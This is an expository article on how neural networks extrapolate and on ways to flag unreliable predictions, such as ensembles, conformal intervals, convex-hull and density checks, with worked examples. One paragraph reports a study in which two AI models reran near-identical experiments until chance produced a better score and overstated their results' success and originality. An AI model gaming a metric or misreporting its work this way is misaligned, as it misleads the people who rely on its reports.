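In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested transformers on sums of two repeating sequences. For example, the repeating sequences 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 add up to 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, which then repeats. The transformers learned the combinations of periods in their training data but failed on new combinations of familiar periods and on periods outside the training range.

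*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a similar failure found by Hill and colleagues, who trained Transformers to fit a linear rule by least squares to input-output pairs in a prompt. The models stopped generalising when the distribution of prompts changed, although a real least-squares procedure would have worked just as well on the new prompts.

### Three explanations and their limits

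A new problem may consist of familiar parts. Gray also trained a Transformer on chains of two operations, such as AND followed by a shift, and left out one of the 49 possible pairs. The network had seen both operations in other pairs, and it did better on the missing pair than methods based on similarity. Its accuracy roughly halved when Gray removed the intermediate results from the training data. A mathematical proof likewise consists of steps that may each be familiar, written out one after another. But knowing the parts is not always enough, since Liu and colleagues' models failed on new pairs of familiar periods.

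Broad training may also enlarge a model's scope. A model trained on most of published mathematics will meet fewer questions unlike anything in its training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining can also give a new input a familiar representation, the learned overlap that Marcus's critics described. Results from Liu and colleagues offer some support. More data and larger models improved performance on new combinations of familiar periods but helped only slightly with periods outside the training range. On this account, broad training mainly reduces how often models need to extrapolate and has not made them much better at it.

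A model that is usually wrong can still produce reliable answers if it makes many attempts and each one is checked. If a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts have an over 99% chance of including at least one correct proof. Without a way to check them, a user would have about five correct proofs among 495 wrong ones. A proof checker isn't trained on examples, so it works on any proof written in its language, even one unlike any earlier proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had been given about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

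Something has to propose the right answer before it can be checked, so checking cannot be the whole explanation. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The model's proposals must therefore have been far better than chance on a question mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades. This is evidence that the model generalised usefully, whatever the mechanism.

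Results are weaker where checking is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated the success and originality of their results in their reports. In a separate test of research agents by Prime Intellect, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

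The Epoch AI result reflects more than the models' ability to extrapolate. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data and still did not match it, so part of the difficulty lay in carrying out the research, not in having a new idea. The result may also soon be out of date. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

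The mathematical results do not refute Rocha and colleagues by their own criteria. They would give up the thesis if a fitted network agreed exactly with a curved rule under the most unfavourable shifts, or if accuracy on such rules kept improving steadily with scale. A model that finds proofs with the help of an exact checker meets neither condition, and it fits their advice to use networks to propose candidates and exact procedures to test them. But the results weaken the practical lesson that a person has to supply the right structure for each new domain, because one general model, with one general proof language, has succeeded in many areas of mathematics.

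Most predictions have no such checker. The signalling engineer can test the 111-metre figure only by running a train at 20 metres per second, or by finding some other sign that the network should not be trusted at that speed.

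## Flagging from the network's own output

A network often behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs. It may give its top class a lower probability, return something close to the average training answer, or disagree with other networks trained on the same data. An engineer can use any of these changes as a warning without taking new measurements. The warning is useful only if the change usually appears when the network is wrong and rarely when it is right.

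To build such a warning, the engineer computes a score, such as the top class's probability, for a held-out set of familiar inputs and sets a threshold that only 5% of them cross. This fixes the false alarm rate, but the engineer can't tell what share of unfamiliar inputs the warning will catch, because the held-out set contains none. False alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the warning always catches it, a 5% false alarm rate still produces about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

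*Beyond the Norms* (Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) calls a regression prediction bad when its error exceeds a limit ε that suits the application. It proves that the best possible rule flags an input x when the probability of a bad prediction at x is above a chosen level γ. With a limit of half a metre, this rule would flag every speed above 3.7 in the yard. But the exact probability is unknown, so an engineer has to estimate it from examples. No errors were measured in the yard at speeds above 3, so any estimate for those speeds is itself an extrapolation.

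### Low confidence

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed, as a simple baseline, flagging an input when a classifier's highest class probability is low. For example, if 5% of held-out images have a top probability below 60%, the engineer flags every image below 60%. Many more elaborate scores followed, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple scores like this one still tend to match the best on standard benchmarks.

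Li and colleagues nevertheless think the whole approach is misconceived. A low top probability means that the network does not strongly favour any one of its known classes, not that the input comes from another distribution. The network can give a low top probability to a familiar but ambiguous photograph, and it can confidently label an unfamiliar one that happens to have the features that separate the known classes. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both.

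In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with its features for cats. The class probabilities depend only on these features, so they can't separate the two animals any better than the features do. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles, larger models and more data do not remove the problem, because the network still learns only to tell its training classes apart.

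Their objection is weaker if the aim is to prevent errors, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network is more likely to be wrong about an ambiguous photograph, so a warning is useful even though the photograph is familiar. But confident answers about unfamiliar images remain a serious problem. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 80% on house numbers, so flagging only answers below 60% confidence would miss many of them. A threshold high enough to catch most of them would also flag more of the photographs that the network classifies correctly.

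### Short representations

The signal in a network's later layers tends to shrink on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues found. An engineer can measure this with the feature norm, the length of the representation φ at a late layer:

√(φ₁² + φ₂² + … + φₘ²)

The threshold is then the length that 95% of the held-out inputs exceed.

This threshold can miss an unfamiliar input if the engineer measures the representation's length before the layer applies its weights. In the earlier example of a layer with two features, the unfamiliar representation was almost as long as the longest familiar one, so the threshold would not flag it. Only the layer's weighted sum of the features, which was zero, set it apart. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the length after multiplying the representation by the next layer's weights.

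In the last layer of a network with one output, however, that weighted sum is the output minus the bias. A small value means only that the output is close to the bias, so the measurement gives no information beyond the prediction. The same measurement in an earlier layer might give some.

For the yard's network, the signal is reversed. The length of its hidden representation is 4.2 at a speed of 3 and 45.4 at a speed of 20, because the output of each active unit keeps growing with speed. For a stationary train, every hidden unit is off and the length is zero. A rule that flags short representations would therefore flag stationary trains and miss the one moving at 20.

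Some unfamiliar images also have longer representations than familiar ones. This was true of the deliberately altered digits and the portraits with impulse noise, whose predictions moved away from the average. An upper threshold on length would catch some of these cases. But one kind of damage may lengthen a representation while another shortens it, so an image with both could have a representation of ordinary length.

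### Outputs close to the average

If unfamiliar inputs push predictions towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), closeness to the OCS is another possible warning. For a classifier, the engineer can compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities and the class frequencies in the training data, and flag inputs for which it is small.

With ten equally common classes, this divergence is ln 10 minus the entropy of the prediction, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. It therefore carries much the same information as confidence. The two signals differ more when one class dominates. If 98% of training scans are healthy, a prediction of "healthy" with 98% probability has high confidence but a divergence of zero from the OCS. A threshold on the divergence could flag this prediction, but it could also flag many ordinary healthy scans, because even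 a clearly healthy scan, with a probability of 99.9%, has a divergence of only 0.016. By comparison, a scan that gets 95% for "diseased" has a divergence of about 3.5.

The evidence for reversion to the OCS also comes from averages over whole datasets. Kang and colleagues point out that their measure is informative only for comparing datasets with about the same mix of labels. Even when these averages show a clear trend, the distance for a single input may not be enough to tell whether that input is familiar.

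Flagging is harder still in regression. A yard network that had fallen back to the OCS would return 3.1 metres, the mean stopping distance in the records. But 3.1 metres is also the right answer for a train at 1.76 metres per second, so no calculation from the output alone can distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the engineer flags every output within 0.4 metres of the mean. The idealised network would then trigger the warning at speeds of 1.7 and 1.8 in either direction, where its answers are right to within 4 centimetres. At a speed of 20 it returns 111 metres, which would not trigger the warning.

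A batch of predictions contains more information than a single prediction. Kang and colleagues observe that predictions for unfamiliar inputs tend to resemble one another. The stopping distances in the yard's records have a standard deviation of 2.8 metres, so if a hundred trains on another line all received predictions near 3.1 metres, the engineer would have reason for suspicion. But a hundred trains all moving at 1.76 metres per second would produce the same pattern.

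### Predicted variance

A network that returns a standard deviation σ as well as a mean can in principle distinguish the two cases, because σ would be 2.8 metres after a fallback instead of the usual few centimetres. The engineer can set the threshold at the value of σ that only 5% of held-out inputs exceed. In Kang and colleagues' tests, σ grew as images became less familiar.

But training fits σ to the errors at the training inputs, so it mainly reflects how noisy the measurements are there. Far from the data, σ is as much an extrapolation as the mean. Suppose a ReLU network returns the logarithm of σ, and σ is 3 centimetres at a speed of 3 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, where the actual error is 289 metres, σ is 16 centimetres if the logarithm rises by 0.1 for each further metre per second. If the logarithm falls by 0.1 instead, σ is half a centimetre, and the predicted uncertainty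 is lower than it was in the yard.

### Making the fallback answer an abstention

Kang and colleagues also propose using the fallback as the warning. The method builds on their reward task, in which choosing the correct class earns +1, choosing a wrong class earns −4 and abstaining earns 0. The system takes the action with the highest reward predicted by the network.

Nobody has to choose a threshold on held-out data, because the rewards imply one. If a class has probability p of being correct, naming it earns

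p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

on average. This is positive only when p is above 80%, so a system with accurate reward predictions abstains below that level.

With ten equally common classes, the OCS is 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. A network whose predictions have fallen back to these averages therefore abstains, but a partial shift can be enough. If the network predicts a reward of 0.9 for the best class on a clear photograph and noise moves this prediction towards −3.5, it drops below zero after about a fifth of the distance.

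An ordinary classifier can treat the same task as a choice between eleven actions: naming one of the ten classes or abstaining. Each training image is labeled with its best action, which is always to name the correct class, so abstaining never appears as a label. The OCS therefore gives 10% to each class and nothing to abstaining, and the classifier keeps naming classes however unfamiliar the images become.

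Kang and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. They added an "oracle", a classifier whose probabilities they had calibrated on the unfamiliar images and which abstained at the threshold the rewards imply. Its reward is roughly what an ideally cautious system could earn, but calibrating it requires labels for the unfamiliar images, which an engineer would not have in practice.

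All three systems earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network and the oracle abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. The reward-predicting network increasingly outperformed the classifier, and its lead was large compared with how far it trailed the oracle.

An ordinary classifier that always answers is easy to beat under these rewards. If its accuracy falls to 60%, it earns 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 per image, so even a system that always abstained would do better. The comparison did not include a harder test, the same classifier with a rule to abstain when its confidence is below 80%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is probably no better than the best existing ones. They wanted to show that the choice of loss affects how cautious a system is on unfamiliar inputs, and the experiment supports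 that.

Whether the network abstains also depends on how common each class is. If 98% of scans are healthy, always answering "healthy" earns 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.9 on average, so a network that falls back to the OCS gives that answer instead of abstaining. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 4 to 100 lowers the average to −1.02, and the network abstains again. But it must then also abstain on any familiar scan if its confidence is below about 99%.

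Finally, the design works only if the predictions fall back toward the average. It does not protect against inputs that push them away from it, or help in a network like the yard's, where predicted rewards would continue in a straight line and might rise.

### Why the members of an ensemble disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Even if each network outputs a single number, the engineer can measure how much they disagree, usually as the standard deviation of their predictions. The engineer flags an input when the networks disagree more on it than they do on 95% of held-out inputs.

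The members of an ensemble usually start from different random weights and process the training examples in different orders. In a bootstrap ensemble, each member also trains on a different random sample of the data. The loss pulls the members towards the same targets only where there are training examples, so their random differences remain elsewhere, for instance in the weights attached to pixels that were always zero in training.

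Training many networks takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, covers several approximations that need less. One of them, Monte Carlo dropout, uses a single network and switches off a random selection of its units each time it makes a prediction.

The three repetitions in the yard, with final slopes of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, can serve as a small ensemble. Above a speed of 3, the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.1 × (x − 3), which is 1.7 metres at a speed of 20. That spread is a clear warning if the repetitions differ by only a centimetre or two inside the yard's range, but it greatly underestimates the true error of 289 metres.

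The error grows as (x − 3)², so the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.1/(x − 3), which is 0.1 at a speed of 4 and about 0.006 at a speed of 20. Multiplying the disagreement by 10 would give the right error at 4, but at 20 it would give 17 metres when the error is 289 metres, so no single correction factor works at every speed. An ensemble can therefore rank inputs correctly by risk and still badly understate its errors.

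### Error bars for nuclear masses

Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, tested error bars of this kind on nuclear masses. Experiments have measured the masses of about 2,400 nuclei, and physicists use neural networks to extrapolate to others. To know the right answer for every nucleus, Pastore and Carnini replaced the measured masses with masses calculated from two theoretical models. They trained on the nuclei that experiments have measured and tested on heavier isotopes of calcium and lead.

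They first tried their methods on 100 points on the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1. For the bootstrap, they trained 100 small ReLU networks on different random samples of the points and drew error bars that contained 68% of the predictions. Beyond x = 1, the bars widened quickly, but the true curve lay outside them from about x = 1.25. After that, the bars kept growing, but more slowly than the error. Dropout gave a similar result.

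For the nuclei, they compared three methods:

| Source of variation | Result beyond the heaviest training isotope |
|---|---|
| One network saved 100 times during training | The bars grew, but the predictions soon clearly disagreed with the true values |
| 100 networks trained on different samples (bootstrap) | The bars contained the true values, but soon became too wide for the predictions to be useful |
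| One network with 5% of its units switched off at random (dropout) | The bars contained the true values for only a few isotopes with one theoretical model, and did better with the other |

The saved copies came from a single training run, so they were highly correlated and varied too little. Pastore and Carnini warn that dropout's better result with one of the theoretical models may be accidental.

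They describe all three kinds of error bar as lower bounds on the extrapolation error, because each omits some sources of error, such as the effect of small changes in the input. The bootstrap bars were too narrow beyond 1.25 in the x² example but, if anything, too wide on the nuclear data. A physicist who did not already know the true values could not have told whether the bars were too narrow or too wide.

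Narrow error bars that miss the true value are dangerous. Very wide bars are less of a failure as a warning, because a physicist who sees one has good reason not to use the prediction.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Members of an ensemble usually have the same architecture and learn from the same data, so they can make the same error. Their disagreement measures only the variance between them, not their shared bias, which made up almost all the error in the yard.

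Rocha and colleagues tested an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances not seen in training, the ensemble's error was 2.42. The members' disagreement was only 0.09 times as large, so a user who treated it as an error bar would have underestimated the error about elevenfold. Every member continued in a straight line in much the same direction, so their agreement reflected their shared architecture and was not evidence about the function.

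Disagreement among an ensemble's members can indicate error on one kind of unfamiliar input but not another. For the ensemble whose members computed r exactly, disagreement at unseen angles was 1.85 times the error, a cautious estimate. At unseen distances, where the error was far larger, disagreement did not reliably indicate it. An engineer who had checked the ensemble only on rotated inputs would have trusted it too much.

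Mixing architectures in an ensemble would make its members disagree more, but the correct answer may still lie outside their range. Rocha and colleagues trained GELU and sigmoid networks to approximate x². At x = 200, the networks gave enormously different answers, both far too low.

Disagreement can also stop growing while the error keeps growing. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that predict the energy of carbon atoms from their arrangement. The training data covered diamond, graphite and graphene, and came mostly from simulations of atoms moving at ordinary to high temperatures. The researchers built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 models, by resampling the data, using dropout, changing the starting weights or saving one network repeatedly during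 training.

They then used the models to calculate larger-scale properties, including how a crystal's energy changes as it is compressed or stretched. Outside the range of the training data, the disagreement between the networks often levelled off or even fell as the error grew. The networks' tanh units may explain this, because they can make each network's output approach a constant. The differences between the outputs then approach constants too, however the true energy changes.

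### Comparisons on engineering data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the broadest recent test for regression. It compares 12 methods, four of them neural networks, on seven datasets. Each method returns an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In the mild shift, the new cases overlapped with the training data but had a different mix. In the severe shift, five datasets required extrapolation, for example to concrete older than any in the training data or to the hottest quarter of a power plant's operating hours. The other two involved a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter.

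The table shows the share of true values that fell inside each neural method's intervals, averaged over the seven datasets. The Bayesian network learns a probability distribution for every weight, and the quantile network predicts the two ends of the interval directly.

| Method | Familiar data | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
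| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% |

The quantile network, which represents only the spread of the data and not uncertainty about the fitted function, did worst. But the methods that do represent this uncertainty also fell far short of 95% coverage. The averages for the mild shift also overstate coverage for some subgroups. The ensemble's intervals contained 91% of the true values overall, but only 81% in the worst subgroup.

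Under severe shift, the ensemble's intervals still tended to be wider for the worse predictions. The rank correlation between interval width and actual error had a median of 0.65 across the datasets, where 1 would mean that wider intervals always went with larger errors. The yard showed the same pattern, with disagreement growing in the right places but not by enough. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling the intervals with errors measured in the new region could restore their coverage. They did not test whether a factor calculated from familiar data would work, and the yard's arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that it would.

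Held-out data also proved a poor basis for adjusting the intervals. Conformal prediction measures errors on held-out cases and sets the intervals' width so that about 95% of those cases fall inside. It guarantees this coverage for new cases if they are exchangeable with the held-out cases, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Three conformal methods, built on decision trees or Gaussian processes, each produced intervals that contained 96% of the true values on familiar data, but 48%, 56% and 75% under severe shift. Networks have the same problem, because held-out errors from one region may not resemble the errors in another.

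Choosing a model's settings by their held-out scores had the same limitation. The rank correlation between improvements on held-out data and improvements on test data was 0.33 for familiar data, 0.40 under mild shift and 0.04 under severe shift, so held-out scores were practically useless for choosing settings under severe shift.

Even without a shift, a badly chosen held-out set can make a warning too lax. The engine dataset contains many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues held out random readings instead of whole engines, the simplest conformal method's coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. In the worst band of remaining engine life, it fell from 90% to 78%. Readings from engines the model has trained on are easier to predict, so the held-out errors were too small.

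Only one of the 12 methods could withhold an answer, and it did so for an average of 98% of cases across the five datasets that required extrapolation. The decision depended on how the new inputs compared with the training inputs, not on the model's output.

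## Flagging by distance from the training data

An engineer can also ignore the network's output and compare the new input with the training inputs. In the yard this takes one subtraction. The fastest recorded train moved at 3 metres per second, so a train moving at 20 is 17 metres per second faster than any on record. With several input variables, there are many ways to measure how far a new case is from the records, and they often disagree.

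### Ranges and combinations

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest training value of each variable and flags an input if any of its values falls outside that range. It treats the variables separately, so it misses new combinations of values that are each within range. In the voting problem, for example, it doesn't flag the unseen case where voters 1 and 2 both vote −1.

In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to ten variables per patient, then searched within each variable's recorded range for the values that gave the highest prediction. The result combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL.

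The range check also raises more false alarms as the number of variables grows. A new value has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the range of 1,000 earlier values from the same source. With 100 independent variables, about 18% of ordinary inputs would fall outside at least one range.

Hotelling's T² takes combinations into account:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the new input, m is the mean of the training inputs, and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. Suppose two variables have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The input (2, 2) fits this correlation and has a T² of 4.2, while (2, −2) does not fit it and has a T² of 80.

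The square root of T² is the Mahalanobis distance. A closely related measure for linear models is leverage. The leverage of an input x is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of training inputs. A common rule flags any input whose leverage exceeds the highest in the training data. The impossible cholesterol reading had a leverage of 8.62, compared with a training maximum of 0.18.

For other models, Ash and colleagues set the threshold at the mean T² of the training inputs plus three standard deviations. In the yard, this rule flags speeds above about 3.4, where the network is wrong by 16 centimetres. But T² measures distance from the centre of the data, so the rule fails when there is no data near the centre. If the yard had recorded only speeds near 3 and −3, a stationary train would have a T² of about zero, and the rule would not flag it. Ash and colleagues leave the problem of gaps between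 clusters to future work.

Hsieh (2020), in *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, tested whether the Mahalanobis distance helps to identify poor predictions. Hsieh trained networks on one period of each of six environmental records, including river flow in Canada and air pollution in Beijing, and tested them on another. An outlier was, roughly, a test input with a larger Mahalanobis distance than 99% of the training inputs. The networks generally predicted better than linear regression on non-outliers but often worse on outliers, where a few networks made very large errors.

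Outliers were sometimes common. For one river, networks trained on data from 1985–1989 were tested on 7,834 later days, of which 991 were outliers, almost 13% instead of the expected 1%. Hsieh suggests three responses to an outlier: extending the network's output in a straight line from the edge of the data, using linear regression, or issuing a "no reliable prediction" warning. Straight-line extension reduced these networks' worst errors, but it would change nothing in the yard, where the network's output is already a straight line.

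### The convex hull and its critics

A point z lies in the convex hull of the training inputs x₁ to xₙ if

z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

for some weights a₁ to aₙ that are never negative and add up to 1. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find such weights or prove that none exist. The hull excludes the impossible cholesterol reading, but it fills in gaps. If all the training inputs lie on a circle, the hull includes the empty middle.

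With many inputs the hull has the opposite fault and excludes almost everything. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below

2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly inside if N is above it. For 100 dimensions this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

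Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains over 99% of the volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concluded from this that a model of high-dimensional data must predict outside the convex hull of its training data even when the distribution has not changed.

Real images do not fill a ball evenly and may lie on a simpler surface, but the hull can still require very many examples in that case. When Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data along a one-dimensional curve, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They also tested 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 learned features that a trained image classifier computes. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull of the training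 images.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A detector that flagged everything outside the convex hull of the training data would flag nearly every ordinary photograph. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models almost always extrapolate in this sense, and that the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise.

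One reply is that an input's distance from the hull matters more than whether it is inside or outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) made this point several months earlier, arguing that CIFAR-10 test images lie so close to the hull that the classifier's decision boundaries have little room to go wrong. Another reply is to enlarge the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes adding a margin around it, for programs that search for the best input to a fitted model and would otherwise move far from the data.

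Both replies accept the geometry, and both require the engineer to decide how far outside is too far.

### The nearest example

Environmental scientists often train a model on field samples and then use it to map a whole continent or the world. One global map of soil nematodes covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although its training data included no samples from either region. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, propose marking on such maps the "area of applicability", where the model's average error should match its cross-validation error. Scientists measure cross-validation error by repeatedly leaving out one part of the data (a fold), training on the rest and testing on the part left out.

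The method has four steps:

1. Standardise each variable and multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
2. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training example, measured in these variables and not on the map.
3. Divide it by the average distance between pairs of training examples. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Compute the index for each training example, using only examples from other folds, and take the value that 95% of them do not exceed as the threshold.

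In their illustration, the nearest example is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. According to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, the published version of the method sets the threshold differently, by adding 1.5 times the interquartile range to the 75th percentile of the training values.

Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% threshold using 972 simulated prediction tasks, in which they knew the true value at every location in Europe. In one task with 50 samples, cross-validation estimated an error of 0.08. The actual error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error.

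The models were random forests, so the figures may not carry over to neural networks. The simulated outcome was also a clear function of the variables, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error where the variables explain the outcome poorly.

In the yard, nearly every recorded speed has a neighbour 0.1 away, so the method flags speeds above about 3.1. If the engineer recorded a speed every 0.01 instead, the method would flag speeds above about 3.01, although the network would be no worse at 3.1 than before. The threshold depends on how densely the engineer sampled, not on how quickly stopping distances change.

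Nearest-neighbour distance can also miss inputs that should be flagged. One mistyped training record with a speed of 20 would make 20 look familiar. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that their index treats an isolated training example the same as one with many others nearby. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that now also reports the local density of training data.

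When samples are clustered, the estimated error and the area of applicability both depend on how samples are left out for validation. Meyer and Pebesma placed ten samples around each of 50 locations. Leaving out random samples gave an error of 0.021, while leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. Each figure roughly matched the true error within its own area of applicability, but the area for the smaller error was much smaller. An engineer who assumed that the smaller error held throughout the larger area would underestimate the error there.

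### Density and learned boundaries

A detector can estimate the density p(x) of the training distribution and flag inputs where it is low. This should handle both empty gaps and stray records, but it works less well when there are many input variables. Deep generative models are networks that learn the distribution of their training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites a 2019 finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that some of these models gave a higher likelihood to images from a different dataset than to the kind of images they had trained on.

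An unusual input can have a high density. One example is a distribution of 1,000 independent variables, each of which is standard normal. Its density is highest where all the variables are zero, about e⁵⁰⁰ times higher than at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 32 from that point. An input of all zeros would pass any density threshold, although the distribution would practically never produce it.

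A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary without estimating the whole density. It computes

α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … − b

where K is a Gaussian kernel, which shrinks as x moves away from a training input, and training sets the weights α and the offset b. The method accepts x if the result is positive. The boundary can have dents and holes, unlike the hull, but its shape depends on the kernel's width. A wide kernel fills in real gaps, and a narrow one rejects ordinary inputs that fall between examples.

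In *Robust Data-Driven Error Compensation for a Battery Model* (2020), Gesner, Kirschbaum and colleagues used such a boundary to decide when to ignore a network's output. They first tried it on ten artificial functions of two variables, with 20 training points for each. The test points covered about three times the area of the training data's convex hull. The networks' average error (root mean squared) was 2.77. Replacing their output with zero outside the learned boundary reduced the error to 1.50, compared with 1.74 when the convex hull was used as the boundary. Zero was a sensible fallback because the functions were centred near zero.

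They then applied the idea to an electric car's battery. A physical model predicts the voltage, and a network trained on driving data predicts the physical model's error, which the system uses to correct the prediction. Outside the boundary, this correction fades out, leaving only the physical model's prediction. They tested this on five drives near the edge of the training data.

| System | Average error | Largest error (normalised) |
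|---|---|---|
| Physical model alone | 0.56 | 0.0159 |
| With the network | 0.37 | 0.0167 |
| With the network, inside the learned boundary | 0.38 | 0.0152 |
| With the network, inside the convex hull | 0.51 | 0.0158 |

The gain on the battery was much smaller than on the artificial functions. The learned boundary cut the largest error by 9% and left the average error almost unchanged, so the network was evidently still useful on much of this unfamiliar data. The hull was too strict and lost about three quarters of the network's improvement. The design is attractive because of its fallback, since there is reason to expect a physical model to be roughly right where there are no measurements. The yard's engineer would need to know the formula x² to have such a fallback.

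### Distance between representations

Distances between raw inputs include differences that do not matter. For example, moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values without changing what it shows. Many detectors therefore compare features, the network's internal representations of its inputs. One fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of the training data and computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new input's features to that distribution. Another, Outside-the-Box, finds the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and flags any input whose features fall outside them.

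These detectors miss any difference that the network does not represent, so they would fail to flag many of the dogs given to the classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Li and colleagues argue that the detectors can also wrongly flag in-distribution inputs, because the representation of such an input can still be far from the others.

The runway monitor that Valentin and colleagues built in 2026 checks whether the features that a landing system needs are present, rather than measuring distance from the training data. The network divides an image into small patches and computes 384 numbers for each. Valentin and colleagues found 512 directions in the space of these numbers, and for most patches, some combination of eight directions closely reproduces the patch's numbers. Some directions respond to runway edges and markings, and others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite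 source.

One method automatically sorted a network's directions by comparing how often each was active in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. The half with the steadiest rates were labelled "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". About 82% of the weight in the network's final step fell on contentful directions. The monitor treats a prediction as unsafe by default, and each active direction on its list can only raise confidence in the prediction.

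With a list of just 34 directions, the monitor correctly distinguished a usable image from an unusable one in 96% of pairs. But the unusable images were crops with all four corners of the runway out of view, so the test mainly showed that the monitor can detect whether a runway is there. It did not show that the monitor can catch a wrong prediction about a visible runway, which is more dangerous for a pilot.

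The contentful share of the weight is also weak evidence of reliability. A second network trained from scratch had almost the same share, 80%, but its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. Valentin and colleagues also point out that if all four image sources have clear skies, a direction that responds to clear skies would count as contentful.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

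A detector may recognise every unfamiliar input and still predict errors poorly. The CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of images brightened by a factor of 2 would make 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images and 1,960 on 10,000 brightened ones. A perfect detector of brightened images would reject all 10,000 brightened images. It would catch 76% of the errors, but it would miss the 630 on ordinary images and reject 8,040 correct answers.

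Guérin and colleagues ran this test with two network architectures and 27 unfamiliar datasets, which contained new classes, damaged images or images altered on purpose to mislead a network. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the known source of each image. Even with new classes, where every answer on an unfamiliar image is wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. With damaged and altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

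They also compared six real detectors. The ranking changed when they scored the detectors on catching errors instead of unfamiliar images, so the winner of a standard OOD benchmark may not offer the best protection against errors. Outside-the-Box, for example, caught the most errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. Excluding misclassified training images when drawing its boxes raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no additional false alarms.

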